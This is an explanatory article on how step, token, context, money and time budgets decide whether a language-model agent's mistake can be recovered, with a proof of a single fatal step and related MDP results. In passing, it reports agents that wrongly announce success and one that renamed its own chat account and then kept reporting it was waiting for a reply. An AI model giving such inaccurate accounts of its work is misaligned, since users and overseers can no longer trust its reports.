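# Budget-bounded recoverability for language-model agents

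## What it means to run out of budget for a repair

Under budget-bounded recoverability, an AI agent's mistake counts as recoverable only if some sequence of actions would repair it and then finish the task within the steps, tokens, context space, money or time the agent has left. An agent can fail because it deleted the only copy of a file it needs, or because it needed ten more minutes to rescue the task. Both runs are recorded as "failed", and much of the research on the subject tries to distinguish them.

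### The agent and its harness

In this field, an agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, describe this cycle for agents that operate a web browser. The harness sends the model the goal, the current page and the agent's earlier responses, extracts an action from the reply (such as clicking a button), carries it out and fetches the new page. The harness also keeps the history and enforces the limits.

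A step is one pass through the cycle. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one turn with one piece of reasoning and one action, though some harnesses let the model request several actions in a turn. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one attempt at a task from start to end.

The developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of an agent fixing a bug in some login code. In its third turn, the agent edits the faulty file and reruns the tests, which pass. In its fourth, it reports that it has fixed the bug. A cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. A cap of three would have allowed the edit but cut off the report, so the run would have ended with an error code even though the login code now worked.

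### Five budgets

The simplest budget is a limit on steps. Whoever sets up the run, usually a researcher testing the agent or a developer deploying it, sets a maximum, and the harness counts the steps. Ishmam and Marino allow their web agents 30 steps. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, allow 100 for an agent that repairs bugs in real software projects, and 8% of its ordinary runs reach that limit. According to *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a run that reaches its limit exits early and the scorer grades whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect.

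The same software can cap messages instead of steps, so it is worth checking which one a budget counts. A step usually adds at least two messages, the model's reply and the result of its action. If the opening instructions take up two messages, a cap of 30 messages leaves room for about 14 steps.

Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, in which a model reads and writes. Again, the tester or developer chooses the cap. Late steps can use far more of a token budget than early ones. By default, UK AISI's software counts both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, and an agent typically rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history, the first ten steps use 55,000 tokens and the next ten use 155,000. A ten-step repair therefore uses nearly three times as many tokens in the second half of a twenty-step run as in the first. *BAGEN*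 (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting only the new tokens in each turn. Under its definition, a run that exceeds its cap ends there and counts as a failure.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the response it is writing. The model's developer fixes its size. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives 200,000 tokens for some Claude models and a million for others. Every turn adds to the window. When it is full, newer Claude models stop in the middle of a response and return a code for the reason, while older ones reject a request that might not fit. Unlike the other budgets, context space can be partly recovered, because the harness or the provider can replace old turns with a summary or clear out old results. But the agent can then lose details it still needs. Ishmam and Marino's harness keeps only the latest page and the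 agent's own responses, so an agent that does not write down an order number has to go back and look it up, which uses up steps.

A money budget usually limits the price of the model's tokens, and the harness stops the run when the bill reaches the cap. *CTFusion* (2026), which tests agents on puzzles from hacking competitions, ends an attempt as soon as it exceeds its budget, whatever state the agent is in. According to Docker's *Budget*, the manual page for a tool that runs agents, the user can limit money, tokens or working time. Any limit left blank is infinite, and if a run is stopped for crossing a limit, a message names that limit. An agent may also spend money through its actions. Lin and colleagues call this an external budget, and they built a warehouse simulation in which the agent buys stock under simultaneous limits on cost, weeks and storage space.

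Time is the least predictable of the five. In UK AISI's example, the tester gives a task 15 minutes and any single command 3 minutes, so that one stuck command cannot use up the whole allowance. The clock also runs while the agent waits for an overloaded server, so a repair that fits within the limit when the server is quiet may not fit when it is busy. The software therefore offers a separate limit that counts only working time, and UK AISI advises testers who use it to keep the ordinary time limit as a backstop.

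Testers often impose several limits at once. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) caps each task in one of its harnesses at 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds. An agent that exceeds a limit gets no second try and is scored on whatever file it has left. A repair has to fit within all three limits, so an agent with 60 commands but only 4 cents left probably can't finish one.

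### A task of twelve actions

Suppose an agent has to order three products in a web shop and send the buyer the confirmation codes. The task takes at least 12 actions, and the agent is allowed 20. After four correct actions, it overwrites the delivery address by mistake. The mistake and its repair add 10 actions, so the task now takes at least 22. The agent can no longer finish within the cap, even though it has 15 actions left and there may be nothing visibly wrong on the screen. Under a cap of 30, it could repair the same mistake and finish the task with 8 actions to spare.

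The *shortest completion* is the smallest number of steps (or the lowest cost) needed to succeed from the current state. *Slack* is the remaining budget minus the shortest completion.

| | Remaining budget | Shortest completion | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake, cap of 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| After the mistake, cap of 20 | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| After the mistake, cap of 30 | 25 | 17 | 8 |

After the mistake, the task is still *recoverable in principle*, meaning that some sequence of actions leads to success if nothing limits its length or cost. It is not *recoverable within budget*, because no such sequence fits into what remains of the cap of 20. Ishmam and Marino's formal condition for recoverability within budget is that, after *t* actions of a run with a budget of *T* steps, some sequence of at most *T* − *t* further actions ends in success.

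A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches success. If the agent had sent the last jar in stock to a stranger, with no way to get it back or find another, even a cap of 3,000 would not help. With the cap of 20, the overwritten address leaves the agent in an *effective dead end*, where success is possible but would exceed the cap.

Small mistakes can add up to an effective dead end. An agent that needlessly reloads a page eight times can still finish the shop task, but a ninth reload makes that impossible, because the 12 necessary steps plus nine reloads come to 21, one over the cap. The ninth reload is no worse an action than the first. Ishmam and Marino make this point about agents that dither or loop, and they prove that under a fixed cap and some further assumptions, every failed run has exactly one first fatal step.

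### Any policy, or this agent

Whether a state is an effective dead end depends on the environment and the remaining budget, not on the agent's skill. Ishmam and Marino describe the fatal step as the earliest one after which no policy (a rule for choosing the next action) could still succeed. Evidence about agents often mixes the question of whether any policy could succeed with the question of whether a particular agent would.

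In the shop example with a cap of 30, 25 actions remain after the mistake and 17 suffice, so some policy succeeds. But if this agent notices the wrong address in only three of every ten continuations, and always completes the repair when it does, its chance of success is 0.3. A more careful agent in the same position might have a chance of 0.9. Shen and colleagues call this chance the *prefix value* and measure it by restarting an agent many times from one point in a run. They define it relative to the agent and the budget because they want to know where a particular agent lost the task.

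If no sequence of actions can complete the repair within the remaining budget, the prefix value is zero for every agent. But an agent can also fail a hundred times from a state that another agent would recover from in a few steps, so repeated failure is weak evidence that the budget was too small. A single success is much stronger evidence that the budget was sufficient, at least where the environment behaves the same way each time, because it provides a sequence that fits.

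Zhao and colleagues use a still weaker notion. For 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, their annotators marked the point after which an error became "empirically unrecoverable". Zhao and colleagues explain that this means only that nobody observed the agent recovering. Each record contains one continuation, so an agent that would have recovered in half its attempts can appear unable to recover if the recorded attempt was one that failed.

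If no repair fits within the budget, the agent needs a larger budget. If a repair fits but the agent does not find it, a hint or a better agent may be enough.

### Whether the budget should count

The simplest reason to count the budget is that many runs end when it runs out. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents on professional engineering software, 1,501 of 3,366 failed runs (45%) ended at the turn limit. In *Reveree* (2026), which has agents take apart compiled programs, half of 852 failed runs ended because the budget ran out. These figures don't prove that the agents were partway through a promising repair, since some may have been looping or stuck in a true dead end that a larger budget wouldn't have fixed. But all of them had a limited number of actions, so a definition of recoverability that assumes unlimited actions doesn't describe their situation.

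The budget also determines when help comes too late. If a stronger model takes over the shop task right after the mistake, under the cap of 20, it has 15 actions left but needs 17, so it fails no matter how capable it is. Ishmam and Marino use a stronger model to correct the failed runs of a weaker one. They point out that starting a correction too early only causes some unnecessary rewriting, whereas after the fatal step no continuation can succeed within the budget. Under recoverability in principle, the stronger model in the shop would count as arriving in time, even though it can't finish the task within the cap.

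An obvious objection is that changing a setting can change whether the same error counts as recoverable. The overwritten address is the same under either cap. The settings are also often rough choices, and UK AISI offers its time limits as examples, not as recommended values. When *Reveree* raised the allowance per challenge from $3 to $5, an agent built on one of Anthropic's Opus models solved 14% of the challenges it had previously failed, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from the extra $2. It sounds odd to say that errors in those runs were unrecoverable until the allowance rose by $2.

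A different complaint is that the cap often isn't what ends a failed run. Of 71 failures in *CURA* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, 64 ended with the agent claiming to have finished and only six at the step limit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents build on their own code through a series of assignments, and the agent cited the time budget as its reason for stopping in only 3% of the failed assignments. An agent that stops at action 14 and wrongly announces success has not run out of budget, so a larger cap would not have helped. Ishmam and Marino's definition does cover this case, though a little legalistically. The announcement ends the run and fixes the result, so if the task was still recoverable just before, the announcement is the fatal step.

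This second complaint seems right, but how widely it applies depends on the agent. *CURA* also reports on a much weaker agent, which reached its cap of 100 steps in 147 runs. The scorer accepted 15 of these runs, so reaching the cap did not always mean failing.

A claim that an error is unrecoverable is incomplete unless it specifies both a state and a remaining budget. For example, "From this state, with 15 actions left, no sequence of actions succeeds" stays true even if someone reruns the task with a cap of 30, because that run has a different budget. Anyone who calls an error unrecoverable in this sense therefore has to report the cap, and preferably the length of the shortest completion if they know it. A reader who knows that the repair and the rest of the task needed 17 more actions can work out whether the error is recoverable under any other cap.

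A report has to give every limit that applied. *Codoku* (2026) is a set of puzzles about program behaviour. It limited time, cost and the number of requests to the model, and 784 of its 1,500 runs exhausted one of the three. Of these, 694 ran out of time. Among the other 90, every run that hit the cost limit was by Claude Opus 5, and every run that hit the request limit was by GPT 5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

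## The fixed-cap case: proof that a failed run has one fatal step

A fixed cap on steps is the simplest budget to reason about, because every action uses one step and nothing adds more. Ishmam and Marino prove in a few lines that every failed run under such a cap contains exactly one step at which the task went from winnable to lost. This result is easy to overinterpret, because the fatal step is often not the one a developer would want to fix.

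### The indicator and its assumptions

Let *T* be the cap and *t* the number of actions the agent has taken so far. The recoverability indicator, ν(*t*), is 1 if the task is still recoverable within the remaining *T* − *t* actions, and 0 if it isn't. It depends on the true state of the website, not on what the agent believes about it. For example, if the delivery address is wrong, ν(*t*) is the same whether or not the agent has noticed.

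The proof needs four assumptions:

- The budget is finite, and the harness enforces it. If the agent ends the run early, for example by sending its final answer, no later action can change the result.
- The environment is deterministic. The same actions from the same start always lead to the same state, so anyone can replay a run exactly.
- The scorer gives a single verdict, success or failure, when the run ends.
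- The task is feasible, meaning that ν(0) = 1. At least one sequence of *T* or fewer actions solves it from the start.

Ishmam and Marino mostly test their agents on copies of websites that run in sealed containers, where determinism holds exactly.

### The proof

The first part is a lemma that once ν has dropped to 0, it stays there. Suppose that, under a cap of 20, a task were lost after 8 actions but winnable after 9. Then some sequence of at most 11 actions would lead from the state after action 9 to success. Putting the ninth action in front gives a sequence of at most 12 actions that leads from the state after action 8 to success. The agent had 12 actions left at that point, so the task was winnable after 8 actions, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any *t*, because putting the agent's last action in front of a winning sequence of at most *T* − (*t* + 1)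 actions gives one of at most *T* − *t*. The argument requires determinism, since the action put in front has to lead to the same state every time.

By the feasibility assumption, ν starts at 1. In a failed run it ends at 0, because the agent has either used all *T* actions or ended the run itself and can't reopen it. Since ν never goes back up, it must drop exactly once, and the step at which it drops is the first fatal step.

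The agent also had a better option at that step. Just before it, ν was still 1, so a winning sequence existed, and the first action of that sequence would have kept the task winnable.

Ishmam and Marino wrote the proof in Lean, using a finite model of the setting. A computer checks each inference in a Lean proof, so there is little reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The proof does not show whether a particular website satisfies those assumptions.

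### Why there has to be a cap

Without a cap, the lemma still holds by the same argument, without the counting. The other half of the proof fails because ν no longer has to reach 0. Ishmam and Marino point out that an agent without a cap can wander indefinitely without its failure ever becoming irreversible. For example, an agent that reloads a page forever destroys nothing, and after a thousand reloads it could still finish the task.

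Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give a sense of how many failures a definition without a budget misses. Their agent, a small model from the Llama family, served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and the scorer judged each run by the final contents of a database. At every point in 596 failed runs, they checked whether the correct changes from the answer key could still produce the right database. The agent took a step that made this impossible in only 66 runs (11%). The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In the other 530, the agent mostly just stopped while the goal was still reachable, often by handing the customer over to a human.

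The count of 66 may be too high, because the check tries only the actions in the answer key. If an agent books the wrong flight, the check may count the task as lost even though the agent could repair the mistake by cancelling.

For the 530 runs without such a step, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which they describe as a convention. Under the fixed-cap definition, giving up in a winnable run is the fatal step, just as a false announcement of success is. But the location of that step may be uninformative, since always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on their three sets of runs by Llama models.

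### Slack

The indicator has only two values, so it gives no warning before it drops. A finer measure follows from the same definition. Write *d*(*t*) for the shortest completion after *t* actions. A winning sequence fits into the remaining budget exactly when *d*(*t*) ≤ *T* − *t*. So ν(*t*) is 1 exactly when the slack,

*s*(*t*) = *T* − *t* − *d*(*t*),

is zero or more, and the first fatal step is the first one that takes slack below zero.

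Every action reduces the remaining budget by 1. The effect on slack then depends on what the action does to the shortest completion:

- A useful step shortens it by 1, so slack stays the same.
- A wasted step leaves it unchanged, so slack falls by 1.
- An error that lengthens it by *k* costs *k* + 1, which is the *k* extra actions plus the step in which the agent made the error.
- A step into a dead end makes it infinite, and no cap is large enough.

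Slack can't rise under a fixed cap, because one action can't shorten the shortest completion by more than 1. If it did, the state before that action would have had a completion shorter than its shortest one.

In the shop task from the previous section, the overwritten address lengthened the shortest completion from 8 actions to 17, so *k* = 9. Counting the mistaken action itself, the mistake added 10 actions to the shortest possible run and was fatal by itself under the cap of 20. Suppose instead that the agent makes a milder mistake in its fifth action, such as putting the wrong product in the basket, with *k* = 5, and then rereads a page three times for no reason.

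| | Remaining budget | Shortest completion | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| After four correct actions | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| After step 5, the mistake | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| After step 6, a needless reread | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| After step 7, a needless reread | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| After step 8, a needless reread | 12 | 13 | −1 |

Step 8 is the first fatal step. Even if the agent does everything right from then on, the cap stops it one action short, with all three orders placed and the message containing the confirmation codes still unsent.

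The fatal step is the last reread, which used only 1 of the 8 spare actions, while the mistake three steps earlier used 6. If the agent had done its three rereads first, they would have reduced slack from 8 to 5, and the mistake would have taken it to −1. The mistake would then be the fatal step, although the agent loses 9 actions in either order.

Failures that consist of many small losses are common among weak agents. Ishmam and Marino found that about 97% of runs by an untrained 4-billion-parameter model ended stuck in a loop. After basic training on a stronger model's actions, about 62% still did.

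### Early and late errors

If a repair takes a fixed number of actions, an early error leaves no more slack than a late one. An agent that makes the *k* = 5 mistake in its first action has 19 actions left and needs 17. An agent that makes it in its eleventh action, after ten correct ones, has 9 left and needs 7. Slack is 2 in both cases, because the first agent needs its ten extra actions for the rest of the task.

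Timing does matter if the agent is slow to notice. Suppose it takes three more actions that rely on the mistake and later has to redo them. That raises the total from 6 actions to 9, and the task fails. If each of the three also takes one action to undo, the total is 12. A mistake in the first action leaves much more room for this kind of delay than one near the end.

There is some evidence that errors go unrepaired for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents working on questions that require research. The error behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.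 A language model annotated the runs, which is a reason for some caution. The paper also defines the symptom as the final wrong output or the end of the run, so the gap measures how long the error survived, not how soon an agent could have noticed it.

In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the name and asking the right person would probably have taken a few actions. Depending on the size of the turn cap, any of those 81 turns could have been the fatal one.

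The timing of an error also affects the risk from later ones. Slack is calculated as if the agent will waste no more actions, so a slack of 2 gives less protection with 17 necessary actions left than with 7. If each further action has an independent 10% chance of being wasted, an agent that erred in its first action finishes within the cap about 71% of the time, and one that erred in its eleventh does so about 95% of the time. The gap arises only because the second agent was lucky enough to get through ten actions without wasting any. Before the runs start, both agents have the same chance of finishing within the cap. An early error does extra damage only if it causes more errors, for example when an agent misreads an order number and then uses it in several later actions.

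### Fatal step and root cause

Ishmam and Marino state that the fatal step need not be the root cause, which in their example is a page that the agent misread three steps earlier. The fatal step depends only on the executed actions, the environment and the cap. The agent's reasoning affects it only through the actions the agent chooses, so two agents that take the same actions for opposite reasons have the same fatal step.

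*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) uses a definition closer to the ordinary idea of a cause. It calls an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and it selects the earliest such error. In the shop run, replacing any one of steps 5 to 8 with a useful action would reduce the total loss to 8 or less, and the agent would finish in time if it then made no new mistakes. All four steps are therefore decisive, and the earliest is the mistake at step 5, whereas the first fatal step is the reread at step 8. A developer who wants to improve the agent should probably start with step 5, while someone deciding during the run whether it is still worth intervening needs to know about step 8.

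An agent's point of no return, the first step from which its prefix value stays near zero, also differs from the fatal step, because it is specific to one agent. It can come before the fatal step but not after it, since every agent's chance of success is zero from the fatal step on.

Ishmam and Marino mention two more limits. On a live website, the same click can have different results on different days. The indicator then becomes the highest achievable probability of success, which can go back up, for instance when a lucky refresh restores an option that had disappeared. The lemma fails, and naming a fatal step requires choosing a threshold first.

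The other limit concerns infeasible tasks, which can't be completed within the cap. If the shop task had a cap of 11, the formula would give step 1 as the fatal step, but the run would have no fatal step because no action at step 1 could have helped. One successful demonstration within the cap is enough to show that a task is feasible.

### Finding the fatal step

The theorem guarantees that a fatal step exists but provides no practical way to find it. A single winning sequence of actions proves that a task is still winnable, but proving that it is lost requires ruling out every possible sequence. With 10 possible actions at each of 12 remaining steps, there are a trillion sequences.

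Ishmam and Marino relied on judgement instead. Their stronger model, GPT-5.5, acts as a "teacher" for the weaker "student" models. It reads a failed run, identifies the first erroneous step and rewrites the student's responses from there. To check the teacher's choices, they asked two people to mark, in 200 failed runs, the earliest step after which success within the remaining budget was impossible. Neither person saw the other's answers or the teacher's.

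They scored the teacher in two ways. Under the strict budget reading, a task is lost only when too few steps remain to complete it. Under the loop reading, it is lost at the start of any loop the agent fails to escape.

| | Teacher early | Teacher exact | Teacher late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget reading | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Loop reading | about two-thirds | about a quarter | roughly 10% |

The two readings can place the failure many steps apart. Suppose an agent with a cap of 30 actions needs 6 more after step 8, but enters a harmless loop at step 9. The loop reading puts the failure at step 9, while the budget reading puts it at step 25. Until then the agent can still leave the loop and finish, but step 25 leaves it with only 5 actions.

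The 93% is less informative than it looks, because the teacher and the annotators were looking for slightly different things. The teacher's prompt asked for the earliest step that set the run on the path to failure and did not mention a budget. In the shop run, a good answer to that prompt is step 5, while a good annotator using the budget reading would mark step 8. The teacher's answers may therefore be early largely because a first mistake can come before the fatal step. The absence of late answers is also weak evidence of skill, since a teacher that always named step 1 would never be late. The result supports the narrower point that asking for the first mistake is a safe way to avoid starting too late.

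### Correction after the fatal step

Even a strong corrector can't rescue a run after the fatal step, because ν is already 0 and, by the lemma, can't return to 1. In the shop run, a corrector that takes over after step 8 has 12 actions left for a job that needs 13. One that takes over after step 7 can still succeed, but only if it wastes no actions.

Ishmam and Marino use this result to show that a trained student would fail on at most a fraction (1 − ρ)(*ε*₁ + *ε*₂) of tasks if it copied the corrected behaviour perfectly. Here ρ is the student's success rate before the correction, *ε*₁ is the share of its failed runs in which the teacher starts too late (always counted as a failure), and *ε*₂ is the share in which the teacher starts in time but still fails.

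The two error rates come from a test in which the teacher took over 15 failed runs at the steps it had named. It solved 14. In the other run it took over at the first step, when the task is assumed to be winnable, so that failure was attributed to the teacher's ability rather than its timing. With *ε*₁ at 0, *ε*₂ at 1/15 and an initial failure rate of 0.70, the bound is about 0.05. The trained student failed on about 0.61 of test tasks, so most of its failures seem to come from imperfect copying rather than from late or bad corrections.

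However, these takeovers hardly tested late correction. Of the 432 steps in the 15 runs, only 29 came before the steps the teacher had named. On average, the teacher took over after about two actions, with about 28 of the 30 still available. Its 14 successes don't show how well it would do with little slack, when a few wasted actions would make it fail the task.

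## Chance, costs and refills: results from reinforcement learning and verification

The fixed-cap proof assumes that each action always has the same result and uses one step. In practice, servers time out, repairs work only some of the time, and some actions use more of the budget than others. Researchers in reinforcement learning (which trains agents by reward) and verification (which proves properties of a system from a model of it) worked out much of the mathematics for such cases years before language-model agents became common. In their models, recoverability is a probability, and a run can be lost even if the agent makes no mistake.

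### Putting the budget into the state

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Actions can also have costs. The word "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

To include a budget, add the amount left, *b*, to the state. The same web page with 15 actions left and with 3 actions left then gives two different states. Let *V*(*s*, *b*) be the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve from state *s* with *b* left (here *s* is a state, not slack). It satisfies

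*V*(*s*, *b*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′, *b* − *c*(*s*, *a*)),

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of the action and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. For each action, one takes the values of the states it might lead to, with the cost already deducted, and averages them by their probabilities. The best action is the one with the highest average. *V* is 1 at the goal and 0 once the agent has overspent.

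If every action uses at least 1 unit of budget, each value depends only on values for smaller budgets, so a computer can fill in a table from *b* = 0 upwards. When every action has a deterministic outcome, *V* is always 0 or 1 and equals the indicator ν from the fixed-cap proof.

### A repair that works half the time

Suppose an agent has broken a configuration file. Each attempt to repair it takes one step and works half the time, regardless of earlier attempts. Once the file works, three more steps finish the task. Without a step limit, the agent succeeds with probability 1, because it can keep trying. With *b* steps left, it can make up to *b* − 3 attempts and still finish, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^(*b* − 3).

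| Steps left | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | about 0.94 | about 0.99 |

The agent can finish in as few as 4 steps, but only if its first repair attempt works. On average it needs 5 steps, 2 for the repair and 3 for the rest. With a cap of 5 steps, it still fails to finish a quarter of the time.

Suppose the agent has 7 steps and every attempt fails. Its chance of success falls from 0.94 to 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and then 0, when three steps remain and the file is still broken. One part of the earlier lemma still holds, that *V* stays at 0 once it reaches 0, because a value of 0 means that no action has any chance of leading to a state with a positive value. But in the deterministic case the agent always had a better option at the step where *V* fell to 0, and here it had none, because trying the repair was the best action every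 time.

Comparing *V* before an action with its average value afterward still separates mistakes from bad luck. With 5 steps left, *V* averages 0.75 after a repair attempt, the same as before, so the attempt is not a mistake even if it fails. If the agent instead rereads a file for no reason, its chance drops from 0.75 to 0.5. With 7 steps left, the same reread lowers its chance by only about 0.06. Under the deterministic definition of slack, both rereads waste one step.

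### When the best action depends on what is left

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives a small example in which an agent has to know what it has already spent. The budget is 5. The first action costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between an action that always costs 3 and one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

If the opening action used 1 unit of the budget, the fixed option brings the total to 4, which is within the budget. If it used 3, the fixed option would bring the total to 6, which is over the budget, so the agent should gamble, which keeps it within the budget half the time. This policy succeeds with probability 3/4. An agent that makes the same choice however much it has used succeeds only half the time, whichever option it picks.

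Minimising the average cost doesn't solve the problem. The option with the fixed cost has the lower average cost (3 against 3.5), but always choosing it gives the worse success rate of one half. Haase and Kiefer compare this to a traveller who must not be late, for whom walking may be better than waiting for a bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

A time limit can have the same effect. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) simulated a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue gives the car a 50% chance of moving forward one place. Overtaking raises that to 80% but adds a 10% chance of a crash that ends the attempt.

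The recursion gives the right choice for the last place before the exit. With one step left, the car should overtake, since that succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting succeeds with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking immediately gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, assuming the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases. An agent choosing between a careful repair and a quick, risky one faces a similar decision.

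### Agents that cannot see the remaining time

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this road with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt their choices to it. Agents without that input could only learn a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and the mixture depended on the random numbers at the start of training.

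Two situations that differ only in the time left look identical to such an agent, a problem called state-aliasing. If a page is worth 0.9 with 20 steps left and 0 with 2 steps left, the agent learns a single value between 0 and 0.9 for both cases.

A second experiment indicates how large the resulting errors can be. Pardo and colleagues placed an agent at random on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put carried no penalty, and each episode (one attempt) ended after three steps. The agent learned a table of values by trial and error, using its estimate for the next cell to update its estimate for the current one, a method known as bootstrapping.

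With a separate table for each time step, the agent learned the best policy, which is to go to the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise stay put. With a single table, it always set off for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there.

During training, a third of the moves from cells not next to a goal were the last move of an episode and earned only the penalty. After the other two-thirds, the agent updated its estimate from the neighbouring cell, so the value of a goal gradually spread to cells too far away to reach it in time. The paper's formula gives a cell four moves from the larger goal a value of about 12. The agent can't reach that goal in a three-step episode, so if the smaller goal is also out of reach, the true value is 0.

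A language-model agent trained under step limits that it can't see might learn a similar habit. It could begin a ten-step repair with four steps left because that repair usually succeeds from that page. Pardo and colleagues note that knowing the elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. An agent that can see its full history can count its steps, but the count is of little use if the limit changes from task to task and nobody tells the agent what it is.

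### Limits of the task and limits of training

Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

The dive is a good policy if the robot's task really lasts 300 steps, but a bad one if the robot should keep moving and the limit exists only to give it more varied experience in training. If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the agent know the remaining time and that nothing after the cut-off count. If the limit is only a training device, they recommend that the agent treat the cut-off as an interruption and count the reward it estimates it would have earned afterwards. Otherwise it learns that a good position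 is worthless just because the trainer stopped the episode there.

With this correction, the robot trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. On the grid, the correction made the agent go for the 50-point goal from every position, which is right if it has unlimited time.

The same distinction helps answer the objection that a test's cap is often a rough choice. If users will run an agent under a cap of 30 steps, a run that reaches the cap one step before finishing has failed at the real task. If the tester chose 30 only to limit the cost of testing, the agent may have been almost certain to succeed from where the same run ended. Recording a failure is then weak evidence of how the agent would do in use, and training on it could teach the agent to avoid a good approach.

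### Dead ends and the price of giving up

Instead of a cap, a model of limited resources can set a penalty for failure and let the agent stop when continuing would be worse than taking the penalty. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) develops this idea for planning problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost.

The standard model for these problems assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, which rules out dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues introduce three classes of problem that allow them:

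- **Avoidable dead ends.** At least one policy from the known starting state is certain to reach the goal. The agent looks for the cheapest such policy.
- **Unavoidable dead ends with a finite penalty.** Their example is a concert in another city. A business jet would almost guarantee arrival, but missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so it makes sense to take a cheaper flight with a risky connection.
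- **Unavoidable dead ends with an infinite penalty.** Here the example is climbing Mount Everest, where the price of failure may be death. Every policy has an infinite expected cost, so cost alone can't rank them. The agent first maximises its probability of success and then uses the average cost of successful attempts to break ties.

Only the finite penalty, *D*, resembles a budget. The simplest rule adds *D* to the cost whenever the agent enters a dead end, but this can give a state with some chance of success a higher expected cost than a state with none. Suppose *D* is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and reaches the goal 1% of the time and a dead end the rest of the time. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end.

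Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay *D* and stop wherever it likes. If *J*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s*, then

*J*(*s*) = min{*D*, min over actions *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *J*(*s*′)]}.

If continuing would cost more than *D* on average, *J*(*s*) equals *D*, as it does in a true dead end, and in both cases the agent accepts the cost *D* and stops. The rule amounts to adding a "give up" action that costs *D* and ends the task, so existing algorithms can solve the problem.

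In the broken configuration file example, the expected cost is 5 steps. With a penalty of *D* = 4, the agent gives up immediately, although it would eventually succeed with certainty. With *D* = 10, it keeps trying even after seven failed attempts, because the expected cost of continuing is still 5. It therefore takes more than 10 steps in about 0.8% of runs. Under a hard cap of 10 steps, all of those runs would fail, because a cap counts the steps already taken and the penalty does not.

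A penalty that is too low can also give success too little weight. In another of their examples, the penalty *D* is 4 and the agent has two options. One costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and the other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner that minimises expected cost is indifferent between them, even though only the second guarantees success. With any penalty above 4, it chooses the second.

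Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has such a threshold, above which the best policies are the same as with an infinite penalty. They don't know a principled way to choose a large enough penalty in advance, but 500 was enough in all 21 benchmark problems they tried. Solving the problems with that penalty was at least ten times faster than with an infinite one.

### The least budget that is enough

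Someone setting a cap usually wants to know how large it has to be. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) treats this as finding a quantile, the smallest budget that gives a required probability of success. One of its examples is the energy a computing service needs at the start to have more than a 98% chance of completing all its tasks, even in the worst case.

For the broken file, the quantile is 4 steps at *p* = 0.5, 7 at *p* = 0.9 and 10 at *p* = 0.99. Each extra step halves the chance of failure, so no finite budget gives *p* = 1.

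To find a quantile, Ummels and Baier calculate the best achievable probability for a budget of 0, then 1, then 2, and so on until it reaches the required probability. The required probability may be unreachable at any budget, so the search needs a stopping point. They prove that if any budget is sufficient, the smallest such budget is below a bound that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

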